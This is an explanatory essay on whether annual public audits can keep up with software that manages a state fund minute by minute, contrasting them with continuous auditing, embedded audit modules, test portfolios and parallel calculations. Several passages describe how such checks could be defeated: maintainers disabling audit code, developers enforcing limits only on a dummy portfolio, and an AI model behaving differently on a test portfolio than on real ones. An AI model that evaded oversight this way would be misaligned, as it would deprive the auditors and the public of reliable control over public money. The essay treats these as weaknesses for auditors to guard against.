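# Continuous auditing versus annual audit cycles for fast-acting automated managers

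## The yearly audit and the manager that decides every minute

An audit is an examination of an organisation's accounts, actions or results by someone who did not produce them and who reports the findings to someone with a right to know. Governments usually audit their own spending once a year, and the report often comes out many months after the decisions it covers. Since the late 1980s, internal auditors have developed an alternative, continuous auditing, in which automated tests check transactions as they occur or soon after. The difference between the two approaches matters more if a government lets software run a large public fund and move its capital at all hours than it did when people made every decision at the pace of meetings and paperwork. Can a report that appears a year later still hold the software in check?

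### Who audits, and what they look for

A public body usually answers to more than one auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation, and external auditors, such as accounting firms, come from outside it. The state's external auditor is the national audit office, which is independent and usually reports to parliament. Rabin and Peled write in *Real-time audit of public agencies* that nearly every country has one, and that independent audit of this kind goes back to the nineteenth century.

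INTOSAI, the international association of these offices, calls them supreme audit institutions. Delegates adopted their founding text, *The Lima Declaration* (2019), at a congress in Peru in October 1977, and INTOSAI reissued it with editorial changes in 2019. Under the declaration, an internal audit service is subordinate to the head of its department but should have as much independence as the constitution allows. The national audit office checks whether the internal service is effective and, if it is, divides the work with it.

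Audits also differ in what they examine. Suppose a public fund buys a stake in a mining company. A financial audit examines whether the fund's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to mislead a reader, and it ends in a formal opinion. The auditor checks that the stake exists, that the fund owns it and that its value in the books is defensible. A compliance audit examines whether the purchase followed the law, the internal rules and the fund's mandate, the written rules on what the manager may buy, how much risk it may take and what it is meant to achieve. A performance audit examines whether the purchase was an economical, efficient and effective use of public money, which it may not have been even if the accounts are correct and the purchase was legal.

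Rabin and Peled recount that auditors dealt mainly with finances for most of the twentieth century and came late to assessing performance. The American audit office began under a 1921 law as the General Accounting Office and became the Government Accountability Office only in 2004.

In a recent example of the newer kind of work, Kazakhstan's national audit office, the Supreme Audit Chamber, examined in 2025 how effective a group of state-backed regional development companies had been. The auditors found independent directors who sat on the governing bodies of five or more organisations in different parts of the country, and concluded that these directors contributed only a formal vote. A check of the companies' accounts would not have revealed this. The chamber told the economy ministry to change the rules, and a director may now sit on no more than three boards, according to the news agency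 Kazinform's report *Тәуелсіз директор енді үштен артық компанияда қызмет атқара алмайды*.

### Why once a year

Parliaments approve budgets one year at a time and organisations close their books annually, so once a year there is a complete set of figures to compare with the approved budget. Under INTOSAI's principles, a national audit office should report its findings to parliament annually, but should also have the power to report particularly important findings during the year.

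Cost is another reason to audit yearly. An auditor who tests a payment by hand asks for the contract, finds the invoice, traces the money to a bank statement and talks to the official who signed. Repeating this work every month would multiply the cost. Even a yearly audit cannot cover everything, and INTOSAI accepts that audit offices will generally have to work from samples.

Sampling gets uncomfortable as the number of decisions grows. A manager that made one decision a minute, day and night, would make 525,600 in a year. If one in a thousand broke a rule, an auditor who drew sixty decisions at random would have about a 6% chance of drawing even one of the bad ones. The odds would be nearly the same at an office that made 5,000 payments a year with the same error rate. But there the auditor would be missing about five bad payments, and with the fast manager about 526. (Auditors improve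 on these odds by picking out large or odd-looking items, which helps only if the bad decisions are large or odd-looking.)

### Before the fact and after it

INTOSAI also distinguishes pre-audit, which reviews a transaction before it may proceed, from post-audit, which reviews it after it is complete. According to the declaration, pre-audit can prevent damage. Its drawbacks are excessive work and blurred responsibility, since an auditor who has approved a payment shares the blame if it goes wrong. Post-audit highlights the responsibility of those accountable, may lead to compensation and may prevent a repeat.

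The declaration lists no drawbacks of post-audit. It calls post-audit indispensable for every national audit office and leaves pre-audit to each country's legal situation and needs. It also calls post-audit the appropriate form for companies in which the state has a large holding. Rabin and Peled write that many offices withdrew from pre-audit as the state grew during the twentieth century, although it remains extensive in Brazil, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Greece. Some offices now also publish findings on a government action before it is complete, a practice known as real-time audit.

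The missing drawback is that the money has already gone by the time of a post-audit. INTOSAI's delegates were evidently aware of this, because the declaration's first section says audit should reveal deviations "early enough to make it possible to take corrective action in individual cases". The same sentence also lists making those accountable accept responsibility, obtaining compensation and making breaches harder in future. A late report leaves little chance of correcting the individual case. A court can still order a person to pay compensation two years later, and a minister can still dismiss somebody, but a program can't pay compensation or be dismissed.

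Manual pre-audit is impractical for a manager that decides every minute, because people would have to approve 1,440 decisions a day. In 1977, when human officials made the decisions, INTOSAI was already worried that pre-audit created an excessive workload.

### One decision on the calendar

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, shows how long the yearly cycle takes. It is a holding company with interests in uranium, electricity, telecommunications and other industries, and it has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). Suppose it had bought a stake in a company on 15 January 2025.

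The fund's board would have had the earliest chance to hear of trouble. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025, describes quarterly reports on critical risks that reach directors within a month of the quarter's end. An audit committee of three independent directors also reviews the internal auditors' quarterly reports. These reports are consolidated for a very large group, so a single purchase would have to be big, or going badly, to appear in them.

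Outsiders wait longer, since the fund closed its books on 31 December 2025 and the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange announced the publication of the audited accounts on 9 June 2026 (KASE, *Consolidated financial statements of SWF Samruk-Kazyna for 2025 and auditor's report*, 2026). The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found that the accounts presented the group's position fairly in all material respects. This financial audit opinion does not cover whether the stake was worth buying.

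On 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of ineffective boards and economic inefficiency at the fund, and the government was instructed to assess the fund's management by 31 March 2027. The owner will conduct this review, rather than an independent audit office, but it is the next assessment of the managers' performance with a fixed deadline.

| Date | Event | Days since the purchase | Decisions since then, at one a minute |
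|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Purchase | 0 | 0 |
| 30 April 2025 | Latest date for the first quarter's risk report to the board | 105 | 151,200 |
| 31 December 2025 | Year end | 350 | 504,000 |
| 9 June 2026 | Exchange announces the audited accounts | 510 | 734,400 |
| 31 March 2027 | Deadline for the government's assessment of management | 805 | 1,159,200 |

The reporting lag is the 160 days between year end and publication. The detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the moment someone outside management learns of it. If only the audited accounts brought the fault to light, this delay could be as long as 510 days for the January purchase and 160 days for a purchase on the last day of December. Some countries also hold a parliamentary hearing on the audit report, which lengthens the wait for a public explanation because it can only take place after the report.

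### What makes a manager automated

An automated manager is software, usually an AI system, that makes and carries out allocation decisions without a person approving each one. How hard it is to audit in time depends on three properties that vary independently.

An automated manager can make decisions far more often than a board. Samruk-Kazyna's board met 21 times in 2025 and considered 79 matters, few enough for an auditor to read every paper. A system that made one decision a minute would make 79 in an hour and nineteen minutes.

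Automated managers also differ in their authority to act. Some recommend actions for a person to carry out, some act unless a person objects within a set time, and some act without waiting for a person. The formal arrangement can mislead, since a person who approves every proposal within seconds provides very little more oversight than a system with no approval step.

Decisions also differ in how easily they can be undone. A fund can sell listed shares within minutes, paying a fee and accepting any change in price since it bought them, but it cannot unbuild a gas pipeline. These properties partly offset each other, because the assets that software can trade every minute are mostly easy to sell again. That offers limited reassurance, since selling a bad position stops the loss from growing but does not recover the money already lost.

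### How close public funds are

Samruk-Kazyna has also gone further in public with AI at board level than any other fund. On 2 October 2025 it presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), a system based on a Kazakh language model, as an independent digital board member with voting rights. The fund's chief executive at the time called this a quantum leap in its press release, *First in the Region* (2025).

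The news reports that followed were right about the vote. The fund's annual report dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025 and lists it as present at six of that year's seven remaining board meetings. When another director joined in December, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) gave the board's size as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

The legality of the seat is much less clear. Kazakhstan's company law reserves board membership for natural persons. The fund relied on a provision of its own statute under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's note to investors, answered that this provision governs who elects directors but not who may be one. The financial regulator took a similar view in a letter to an association of minority shareholders,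 which the Russian news agency ТАСС quoted in January 2026 (*В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*). The regulator wrote that the natural-person rule is mandatory and covers every joint-stock company, state-owned or not.

After that, public sources are inconsistent about whether SKAI is on the board. When a director left in March 2026, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) listed six remaining members, and SKAI was not among them. But *Board of Directors*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report, includes a director who joined in April 2026 and lists SKAI as one of eight members, though not as one of the four independent directors.

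SKAI has made modest use of its seat. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI supplied figures on purchases from domestic producers at its first meeting, and says it can process market data in real time and generate decisions on each agenda item. In January 2026 the fund's digital director told a briefing that SKAI had voted "for" on practically every item, like the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). The board decides by simple majority, so the extra vote seems unlikely to have changed any decision. People also have to give the system its papers and, as Ospanov points out, somebody has to sign its ballot when the board votes in writing. The board did that at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025.

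SKAI is therefore not an automated manager by the three properties. It took part in decisions about once a fortnight, held one vote in eight, and could not carry out any decision by itself. It has only one of the properties, that its decisions are hard to undo, since the board's powers include large bond issues and buying or selling 10% or more of another company. Ospanov's other case is even further from an automated manager. International Holding Company, a listed investment company in Abu Dhabi, created a place on its board for an AI observer that analyses the discussion and makes recommendations.

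The changes below board level may matter more. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports that the fund uses more than 35 AI agents in areas including finance, procurement and investment. The fund plans to extend them to its portfolio companies from 2026, and within two years it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions. On paper a person still decides, but the Supreme Audit Chamber's finding about overstretched directors shows how easily approval can become a formality, even without software. Samruk-Kazyna is exempt from the new limit on board seats.

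So a public fund whose capital moves every minute on a machine's sole authority is still a hypothetical case, at least as far as these examples go. It is a case worth working out before a government builds it, because there is a simple argument that the existing audit system would be useless against it:

1. Harm builds up between reports.
2. Much of it cannot be undone.
3. The prospect of a late report does not change the manager's conduct.
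4. Nothing else restrains the manager in between.

Therefore late audit cannot constrain it.

In this argument, an audit constrains the manager if it makes the harm smaller than it would have been without an audit. If little harm built up between reports, a late report would matter little. If the harm were reversible, the report could prompt the repair. If the manager, or the people who build and instruct it, behaved differently because a report was coming, the audit would reduce harm before it was published. The argument also needs the fourth premise, because a yearly auditor can test whether the trading limits, supervisors and off switch that act on the manager every day work, and can get them fixed if they don't. An audit could constrain the manager that way even if it came far too late to stop a single trade.

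## What continuous auditing is and what it is not

Continuous auditing tests an automated manager's decisions as it makes them, which is an obvious remedy if a yearly audit comes too late. Several other practices resemble it and have similar names. Some of them alert someone outside management to a fault within minutes, while with others, outsiders don't find out until the annual report.

### Prompt rather than frequent

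*Continuous Online Auditing* (Kogan, Sudit and Vasarhelyi, 1999) defined continuous auditing as auditing that produces results at the same time as the relevant events or shortly afterwards. This definition limits the delay between an event and the audit result but sets no minimum number of audits a year, so infrequent audits can still be continuous if their results are prompt.

Suppose a fund's mandate caps any single holding at 5% of the portfolio, and the fund changes the cap about once every three years. An automated test that alerts the internal auditors within a minute of each change is a continuous audit of the cap, even though it raises only about one alert every three years. An auditor who checks trades every night is not auditing continuously if those trades are always six months old.

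The longest acceptable delay depends on what the auditor is examining. A week after a fund decides to build a pipeline, construction has probably not begun, but a manager that makes one decision a minute will have made another 10,080 in the week after a faulty trade. A promise to audit such a manager continuously therefore means little unless it includes a figure for the delay.

The Canadian and American institutes of accountants used similar wording in 1999 but also required independent auditors to give written assurance in a series of reports, each issued at the time of the events it covers or shortly after. An automatic alert to an audit team would not meet this definition, though it would probably meet the one by Kogan and colleagues.

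### Auditors' tests and management's tests

*Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, the 2025 guide of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, distinguishes the two activities by who is responsible for them. Continuous auditing is the ongoing assessment of risks and controls by internal auditors. Continuous monitoring can use nearly identical techniques, but it is management's own ongoing review of whether its controls work. Management here includes the people who run the operation and the specialist departments, such as risk and compliance, that oversee them.

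According to the IIA, the less management monitors a process, the more tests internal auditors should run themselves. Where management monitors a process from end to end, auditors can drop duplicate tests and check whether the monitoring is reliable. They would review the anomalies it detected, how managers responded, the security of the monitoring software, and the controls over changes to it.

This saves work but leaves the auditors with fewer observations of their own. If a fund's monitoring system reads the wrong prices, an auditor who examines only the monitoring may find a secure, well-run system that reports no breaches. A few independent tests, using data from the bank that holds the fund's securities, would guard against that.

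According to the IIA, tests of controls can be effective without running in real time. Their frequency should depend on the level of risk, the timing of business activity, the time needed to set up the tools and how closely management already monitors the controls. Auditors might look for duplicate invoices daily, test payroll every pay period and examine company purchase cards monthly, when the statements arrive. Automated controls seldom change, so auditors might check them whenever the IT department releases new software.

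The advice on automated controls suits the trading limits of an automated manager. An auditor first confirms that the limits are active and match the mandate, and then tests for changes to them. The amount of work hardly depends on the number of trades. Checking only for changes would miss a fault that let trades bypass an unchanged limit, however, so the auditor also needs to test the trades themselves. The auditor can do this without waiting for a statement, because the data exist as soon as the manager trades.

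### Three questions

People confuse continuous auditing with continuous monitoring, continuous financial reporting, pre-audit and real-time audit. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who owns the test, who receives the alarm and when anyone publishes a conclusion.

| Practice | Who owns the test? | Who receives the alarm? | When does anyone publish a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous auditing | Auditors | Auditors, who then tell management or the board | Soon after the event, often only inside the organisation |
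| Continuous monitoring | Management | Management | Usually never |
| Continuous financial reporting | Nobody, since it is not a test | Nobody | Figures appear constantly, without an auditor's conclusion |
| Pre-audit | Auditors | The official who wants to spend | Usually never, though the official gets an answer before the transaction |
| Real-time audit | The national audit office | The audited body, parliament and the public | Before the government action is complete |

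Continuous financial reporting changes how soon people see the figures. A fund could put its market value on its website and refresh it every few seconds, but nobody independent would have checked that the assets existed or that the manager had kept to its mandate.

Unlike pre-audit, a continuous audit normally lets the transaction through and flags any problem afterwards, sometimes within seconds. It therefore can't prevent the first bad trade, though it may prevent the next one. But it largely avoids the unclear responsibility that worried INTOSAI.

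Real-time audit has the least in common with continuous auditing, although its name sounds the most similar. Rabin and Peled describe it as an examination of how officials are managing one defined action over a limited period, not as the automated monitoring of continuing activity that companies use.

### Live screens and yearly opinions

Finland's arrangement is harder to classify. The National Audit Office of Finland conducts annual financial audits of government accounting offices, but its auditors also see agencies' transactions in real time, according to an official who described the system to Rabin and Peled in July 2020. They review the data at regular intervals. If they find a mistake, missing data or a possible breach of the rules, they alert the audit team or its director and tell the agency, which can correct the entry before it closes its accounts.

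The official called this "close to real-time auditing". Rabin and Peled instead classify it as an advanced form of continuous auditing, because the office issues no opinion until its annual reports. The answers to the three questions support their classification, since auditors own the test and receive the alarm, and the office publishes its conclusions once a year. Under the accountants' institutes' 1999 definition, however, it would not even count as continuous auditing, because no written assurance follows soon after the events.

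Suppose a Finnish agency pays a grant twice in March. If the auditors noticed at their next review, the error would have gone undetected for no longer than the gap between two reviews, and the agency could correct its books and ask for the money back. Parliament would still wait as long as before to hear of the payment, and it might never hear of it if the final accounts were correct.

The same routine would do less for a fund with an automated manager. A bookkeeping error can be fixed by correcting the entry, but a trade that lost money has usually been recorded correctly. Finding it early would help only by stopping similar trades.

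The yearly opinion also offers less certainty about controls than about figures, although controls are the more urgent subject for an automated manager. Under Valtiontalouden tarkastusvirasto's *Tilintarkastusohje* (2025), the Finnish office's guideline for financial audits, auditors give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement and that the agency followed its budget. They give only limited assurance on internal control and operational efficiency, which means they report only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

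The Netherlands has a similar system, but its auditors are closer to the government. The Central Government Audit Service, which answers to the finance minister, monitors ministries' digital accounting systems to identify irregularities as they arise. Rabin and Peled note that in both countries the practice covers only financial transactions. The Netherlands Court of Audit provides the independent opinion on ministries' annual reports through its *Regularity audits*, which rely on the service's work where necessary. The service is external to a ministry but, from parliament's perspective, still part of the government, so whether its findings reach someone outside management depends on whose management is in question. It would be a weak outside check on a state-owned fund that answers to the finance minister.

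Automation by itself doesn't make an audit continuous. In 2026 the National Audit Office of Lithuania began using Finauto, a tool that flags duplicate transactions, negative expenses and other risky entries for auditors to examine. The office's *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania* describes the tool as a way to keep pace with growing flows of data. Whether the audit is continuous depends on how soon after a payment the tool runs. At least one of its tests, which looks for adjustments made after the accounting period closes, can't run until then.

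### When management runs the test

A fund's risk desk might check every hour whether the automated manager's positions are within their limits. Even at 8,760 checks a year, this is continuous monitoring rather than continuous auditing, because the desk belongs to management and its alarm goes to the head of risk. If the automated manager makes one decision a minute, the desk can catch a breach within about 60 decisions, but nobody outside management will know unless the desk tells them.

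If the internal auditors received a copy of every alarm straight from the system, with the risk desk unable to filter it, the detection delay would also fall to an hour. They could get this copy through an embedded audit module, which is code inside the fund's system that captures transactions to the auditors' specification.

A test can also change from continuous auditing to continuous monitoring without any change to its code. The IIA accepts that internal auditors may design a test, run it for a while and hand it over to management. Once management owns the test and receives its alarms, it is continuous monitoring. The auditors then have to check whether management is running it properly. The IIA warns them against taking ownership of the monitoring because that may impair their independence. An auditor who operated a fund's main check on its trades would eventually have to judge their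 own work.

This boundary caused arguments from early on. Vasarhelyi, one of the three researchers behind the 1999 definition, told the magazine CFO about a continuous auditing system that the telephone company AT&T tested over four years but never put into use, partly because other departments resisted it. Critics in those departments said, "This is not auditing, it's monitoring." Vasarhelyi answered that auditing is supervision. He had a point, since auditing and monitoring both involve watching for deviations, but his critics had noticed that a department that watches an operation all day can easily come to be seen as one of its managers.

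The Dutch government is preparing a much larger handover. Under Ministerie van Financiën's *Transitieplan controlebestel* (2026), which the lower house of parliament requested in January 2026, the Court of Audit will certify ministries' annual reports itself from the 2028 financial year. The Central Government Audit Service will do only internal audits, apart from a few special tasks. Ministries will have to check for themselves whether their spending was lawful, which the service now does partly as a by-product of certification. A commission estimated that about 300 full-time posts would move, 225 to the Court of Audit and 75 to the ministries, before cuts of 20% that take full effect in 2030.

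The ministry argues that stronger internal checks will help ministries notice risks and respond in time. That is plausible, since the people closest to a payment can act on a warning soonest. But a ministry that checks its own spending also decides what to do about an awkward result. The Court of Audit's certification will be more independent than the present arrangement, because the finance minister will no longer be responsible for the auditors who carry it out. The court also hopes to rely on ministries' internal controls as much as possible, so it will have to test them carefully. A working group on the lawfulness checks is due to report at the end of 2026, including on whether the ministries have enough expertise.

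Parliament's timetable will change very little. The parties to the plan hope that, starting in 2029, ministers will account for the previous year's spending on the third Wednesday in April instead of the third Wednesday in May.

### How widely organisations use it

The most recent direct figure for the use of continuous auditing seems to be from 2015, when 44% of internal auditors surveyed reported at least moderate use of "continuous real-time auditing". FM Magazine's *How internal audit can make better use of technology* reports a rise of seven percentage points since 2006. "Moderate use" could mean anything from extensive auditing to a couple of tests on expense claims.

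Later surveys do not measure how many departments audit continuously. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025) surveyed 405 heads and directors of internal audit in October and November 2024, mostly at organisations headquartered in the United States. AuditBoard (2025), which sells software to auditors, reports that 74% of the heads of internal audit named continuous monitoring as an important technology skill for the future, but only 28% said their departments made high or advanced use of data analytics. Even a department with advanced analytics could run its analyses only once a year. The IIA's *2026 Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) has chapters on budgets, staff, audit plans, duties and reporting lines, but none on technology.

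Older surveys included more direct questions about continuous auditing, but their results are hard to reconcile. *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation* (Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta, 2012) compares its own results with those of the accounting firms PwC in 2006, KPMG in 2010 and Grant Thornton in 2011.

| Survey | Fully operational | Partly in place | Planned | No plans |
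|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2006 | 13% | 37% | 31% | 19% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 13% | 3% | 77% |
| Grant Thornton, 2011 | 33%, with partly in place | included at left | 67%, with no plans | included at left |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2012 | 21% | 22% | 16% | 40% |

The apparent fall in use from half of organisations to a fifth between 2006 and 2010, and the apparent doubling by 2012, arose because the survey firms questioned different people. People who answer a questionnaire about continuous auditing are also probably more interested in it than those who don't. Gonzalez and colleagues sent their continuous auditing questionnaire to 9,013 members of an accountants' association in May 2011 and got 210 usable replies, a response rate of 2.3%.

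Their survey is more useful for what it shows about the systems that existed. Internal audit owned the system in 77% of cases but carried out the testing in only 58%. IT management did the testing in 19% and risk management in 16%, and some of that work would count as monitoring under the IIA's definition. Among companies without a system, 76% said they had not looked into continuous auditing yet, while cost and missing technology were less common reasons.

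The tests were also less frequent than the name suggests. Only 13% of the systems ran in real time and another 13% ran by the minute, hourly or daily, while 61% ran monthly or quarterly. Monthly testing can still be prompt if the relevant event is a monthly card statement. But an automated manager that decides every minute and is tested only once a month could make about 43,000 decisions between tests.

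## How audit tests are built into a running system

How promptly auditors can test an automated manager depends partly on where they get their data. They can put their own code inside the manager's software, or copy data out of it and run the tests on a separate machine. Code inside the software captures more detail, but the audited party can tamper with it more easily. Most of these techniques date from the mainframe era, but they suit an automated manager well enough because it is also a program that turns incoming data into transactions.

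### Code inside the system

Groomer and Murthy (2018) built embedded audit modules with the database program INGRESS, and an interface that let auditors look up what the modules had stored. Their paper, *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, first appeared in 1989 and discusses using modules to check whether controls worked and whether the figures were right.

Suppose a fund's auditors want to know when a holding approaches a 5% cap. They add a check to the software just after the automated manager sets the size of an order and just before the order goes to a broker. If the order would take any holding above 4.5% of the portfolio, the check copies the order, the time, the price and the resulting holding into a file. The order then continues to the broker after a very slight delay.

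A module captures only what its designers anticipated. *The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives the example of an employee who may approve purchases of up to $1,000 and repeatedly splits larger ones to stay below that limit. A module that checked each purchase against the limit would flag none of them. An automated manager could produce the same pattern without anyone trying to evade a rule, because trading software commonly splits big orders to avoid moving the price. Auditors should therefore test the size of the resulting holding rather than the size of each order.

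Vasarhelyi also warns that probes inside a large system can slow it down, and he advises auditors to install them when the system is already due for a major change. A fund that trades quickly could reasonably object that the auditors' code would slow its trading, and the auditors might find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

The people who maintain the software usually also have access to the module, so they could switch it off deliberately or disable it by accident in an update. The auditors' file would then be empty, as it would be if every order had been fine.

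The module writes flagged transactions to the audit review file at once, but auditors don't see them until they read the file. If they open it every Friday morning, an order flagged on Monday morning waits four days. Sending a message to the auditors' phones would remove most of this delay without changing the module.

The auditors can also have the module store a random sample of ordinary orders. Vasarhelyi points out that automating a clerk's work also removes what he calls the "sniff test", in which a supervisor might notice that something looks odd. A person who looks through a few dozen ordinary orders each week might notice a fault that nobody had written a condition for, although a sample this small would usually miss rare faults.

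Auditors can use snapshots to find out where an order went wrong. They tag an order, and the software copies the relevant data before and after each processing step. If the manager bought 100 million shares when 10 million would have been reasonable, auditors can see from the snapshots whether it started from an extreme forecast or multiplied by ten when it calculated the order size. Snapshots are useful for explaining a known fault but poor for finding new ones, because they cover only tagged orders and don't flag errors. If an AI model made the forecast, the snapshots record its inputs and output but not why it produced that forecast.

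### Fictitious trades and parallel calculations

With an integrated test facility, auditors can check whether controls work without waiting, possibly for years, for a real breach. They create a fictitious entity in the live system, such as a dummy fund portfolio with an imaginary $100 million, and send prepared transactions through it.

The auditors work out the correct result of each test in advance. Suppose the software enforces the 5% cap with a hard limit, which blocks a forbidden trade before it executes. The auditors submit one order that would take a holding to 4.9% and another that would take it to 5.1%. The software should accept the first and block the second. Because both orders run through the same program as real orders, the test can reveal a limit that worked in the developers' test environment but is inactive in the live system. It can also show whether an embedded module is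 still working, since the orders should appear in the review file.

The auditors have to keep the fictitious trades out of the fund's accounts and, more urgently, out of the market. If they intercept the orders before the broker receives them, they don't test the connection to the broker. Developers who know which portfolio is the dummy could also write code that applies the limit only there. Even if they don't, an AI model may treat a portfolio with no trading history differently from a real one, so good results from the dummy are stronger evidence about the fixed rules around the model than about the model's own choices.

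Continuous and intermittent simulation checks a system's calculations on real transactions. The auditors write their own version of a calculation that the system performs, such as the size of a holding after a trade. Their program examines transactions as they reach the database and selects those that meet the auditors' criteria. It repeats the calculation for each one, compares its result with the system's, and records any discrepancy in a file. The method is called "continuous and intermittent" because the program runs all the time but recomputes only some of the transactions.

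Some designs can also hold a transaction until someone explains the discrepancy. This would stop a bad trade but turn the test into a pre-audit, with the drawbacks INTOSAI listed.

Parallel calculation works best where there is one right answer. For example, two programs should agree on how many shares the fund owns after buying 10 million more. To recompute a forecast, the auditors would need the same version of the model, the same data and the same random numbers, if the model uses any. An identical result would show that the installed model had produced the forecast, but not that the forecast was sensible.

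### A separate machine at AT&T

In the late 1980s, AT&T's internal auditors thought the company's large computer systems could be a very large exposure. In response, Vasarhelyi and his colleague Halper developed the Continuous Process Audit System. They put their software on a separate workstation because working directly on the mainframes would have been too intrusive and too expensive.

The mainframes already produced reports for the people who ran the business. According to Vasarhelyi, the only change to the audited application was an instruction to send copies of certain reports to the auditors. The workstation stored each copy, extracted selected figures into a database and compared them with the auditors' standards.

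The simplest of these figures, which Vasarhelyi calls metrics, came directly from a report. For a billing system, they included the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors and the total value of the bills issued. He calls relationships between metrics "analytics". For example, the amount billed should equal the amount received for billing, minus whatever failed the system's checks, adjusted for any change in the amount held over. A slide from Rutgers University reproduces a billing screen dated 1 April 1989. It appears to show 1,000 records, of which two failed with errors, 988 reached the next step and ten were missing.

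Vasarhelyi later extended the idea to a whole chain of steps. In his fictitious example, other telephone companies send in records of long-distance calls on magnetic tape. On average, 2.3 tapes make up one dataset, a dataset contains 130,000 calls and a call costs $0.71. Discount plans take 25% off for 47% of the customers. The expected value of one tape is therefore:

130,000 ÷ 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

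If 100 tapes arrive and the company bills $3 million instead of about $3.5 million, calls have probably gone missing or the software has priced them wrongly. But a test based on average billing per tape could raise a false alarm when the mix of senders changes, because the number of tapes per dataset varies by sender. Vasarhelyi gives a ratio of 0.7 for independent telephone companies and 2.7 for the Bell companies.

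A fund can often use exact equations in place of averages. Yesterday's shares plus purchases minus sales should equal today's shares, after adjusting for events such as share splits. An auditor with all the records does not need to allow for normal variation, so even a difference of one share needs an explanation.

The auditors' rules, alarm levels and stored copies were all on the separate machine, which people who maintained the billing system had no need to access. This made it harder for the audited party to alter them. To hide a fault, they would have had to falsify a report that managers used to run the business, or stop the copies from arriving. Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The lowest is for problems with the audit system itself, which could include a missing report. The higher levels go to operating managers, then to auditors and, in a serious crisis, to top management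 as well.

This independence limited the detail available to the auditors. The reports were mostly summaries, so opposite errors could cancel out, and the auditors could not always follow a single bill. The reports were also daily, which Vasarhelyi counts as continuous but which would be slow for a manager that decides every minute. He therefore expected later versions to put modules inside the audited system. He also mentions a less intrusive alternative, copying the log that a database keeps for recovering from crashes. Such a log records individual changes, so it would probably suit a fund better than copies of daily reports.

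Vasarhelyi and Halper tested the prototype on two very large financial systems, and the hardest part was finding out what to test. The knowledge they needed was scattered among manuals, system charts, managers and auditors. Inexperienced auditors, who were used to working from a few days of data, tended to look only at flowcharts and simple totals. Vasarhelyi admits there was "very little validation" of the system's rules. A test that applies an unvalidated rule every day may produce prompt but wrong results.

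### The Siemens pilot

Auditors at the engineering company Siemens automated because they were short of time. Walker (2015) reports in the master's thesis *Continuous IT System Auditing* that an audit of SAP, the business software Siemens used throughout its operations, took almost 70 person-days at a single site. The auditors could visit each site only once every two years, too seldom to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law on corporate controls and reporting.

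*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes the pilot that followed in the company's US internal IT audit department. The test system was completely independent of the company's business software and could read from it but not change it. It tested controls, which might include a setting that stops the same employee from both ordering goods and approving the payment.

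With read-only access, auditors cannot damage the live system, and managers cannot blame them for an altered record. But the auditors still have to trust the software's output. The pilot took its data through the application rather than directly from the underlying database, so a fault in how the application reported a setting could also have made the test result wrong.

Walker reports that the company's auditors first estimated they could automate 25% of their audit actions and later found they could automate 68%, many of which went from a two-year cycle to a daily one. He credits these figures to a 2012 paper by Vasarhelyi and others. From the original account of the pilot, he cites a different result: half of the controls needed little or no change to work with the new system, and the auditors could re-engineer "an additional fourth". The total is 75% if this means a fourth of all the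 controls, or 62.5% if it means a fourth of the remaining half. The 68% is therefore plausible, although it measures audit actions rather than controls.

Alles and colleagues conclude that people greatly underestimate how much of auditors' procedures and judgment can become explicit rules, which is consistent with the rise from 25% to 68%. They also found that the auditors had to redesign some of their work to separate what could be written as rules from what could not.

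Walker calculates that a labour saving of 68% would be worth $53 million in the first year and $271 million over five years. The 68% figure doesn't support this estimate, because it is a share of the actions, which may not take up the same share of the time. The remaining actions probably include the slow ones, such as interviewing staff and deciding whether an explanation is believable. Siemens expected to drop some of the remaining actions, though, because daily tests would provide stronger evidence than the old procedures had.

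Current software can test settings in a similar way. Compact's *Continuous control monitoring*, a trade magazine article, describes an SAP product that checks the setting for the three-way match, a control that compares an order, a delivery and an invoice before payment. If the setting is correct, the software reports the control as effective. If not, it sends the result to the person responsible for the control. That person would normally be part of management, so the auditors would need to receive the result separately.

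The same product can read a setting's history of changes. Suppose someone raises a fund's cap on a single holding from 5% to 8% at 10:00 and restores it at 10:30. A test that reads only the current setting at midnight finds 5% and passes it, although the automated manager has made 30 decisions under the wrong cap. The history shows both changes. The history is available only if the table is flagged for it, so the auditors should also check that nobody has removed the flag.

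### From broken rules to unusual patterns

The Siemens pilot tested controls rather than transactions. In 2014 Kogan, Vasarhelyi and two colleagues used a large health care provider's procurement records to simulate a system for testing transactions.

One continuous auditing design has two layers. The first checks transactions against fixed rules and reports violations as exceptions. The second uses statistical models of how orders, deliveries and payments normally relate. For example, if a hospital orders more gloves this week, deliveries should rise some days later, and payments after that. This layer reports large departures from the models' predictions as anomalies.

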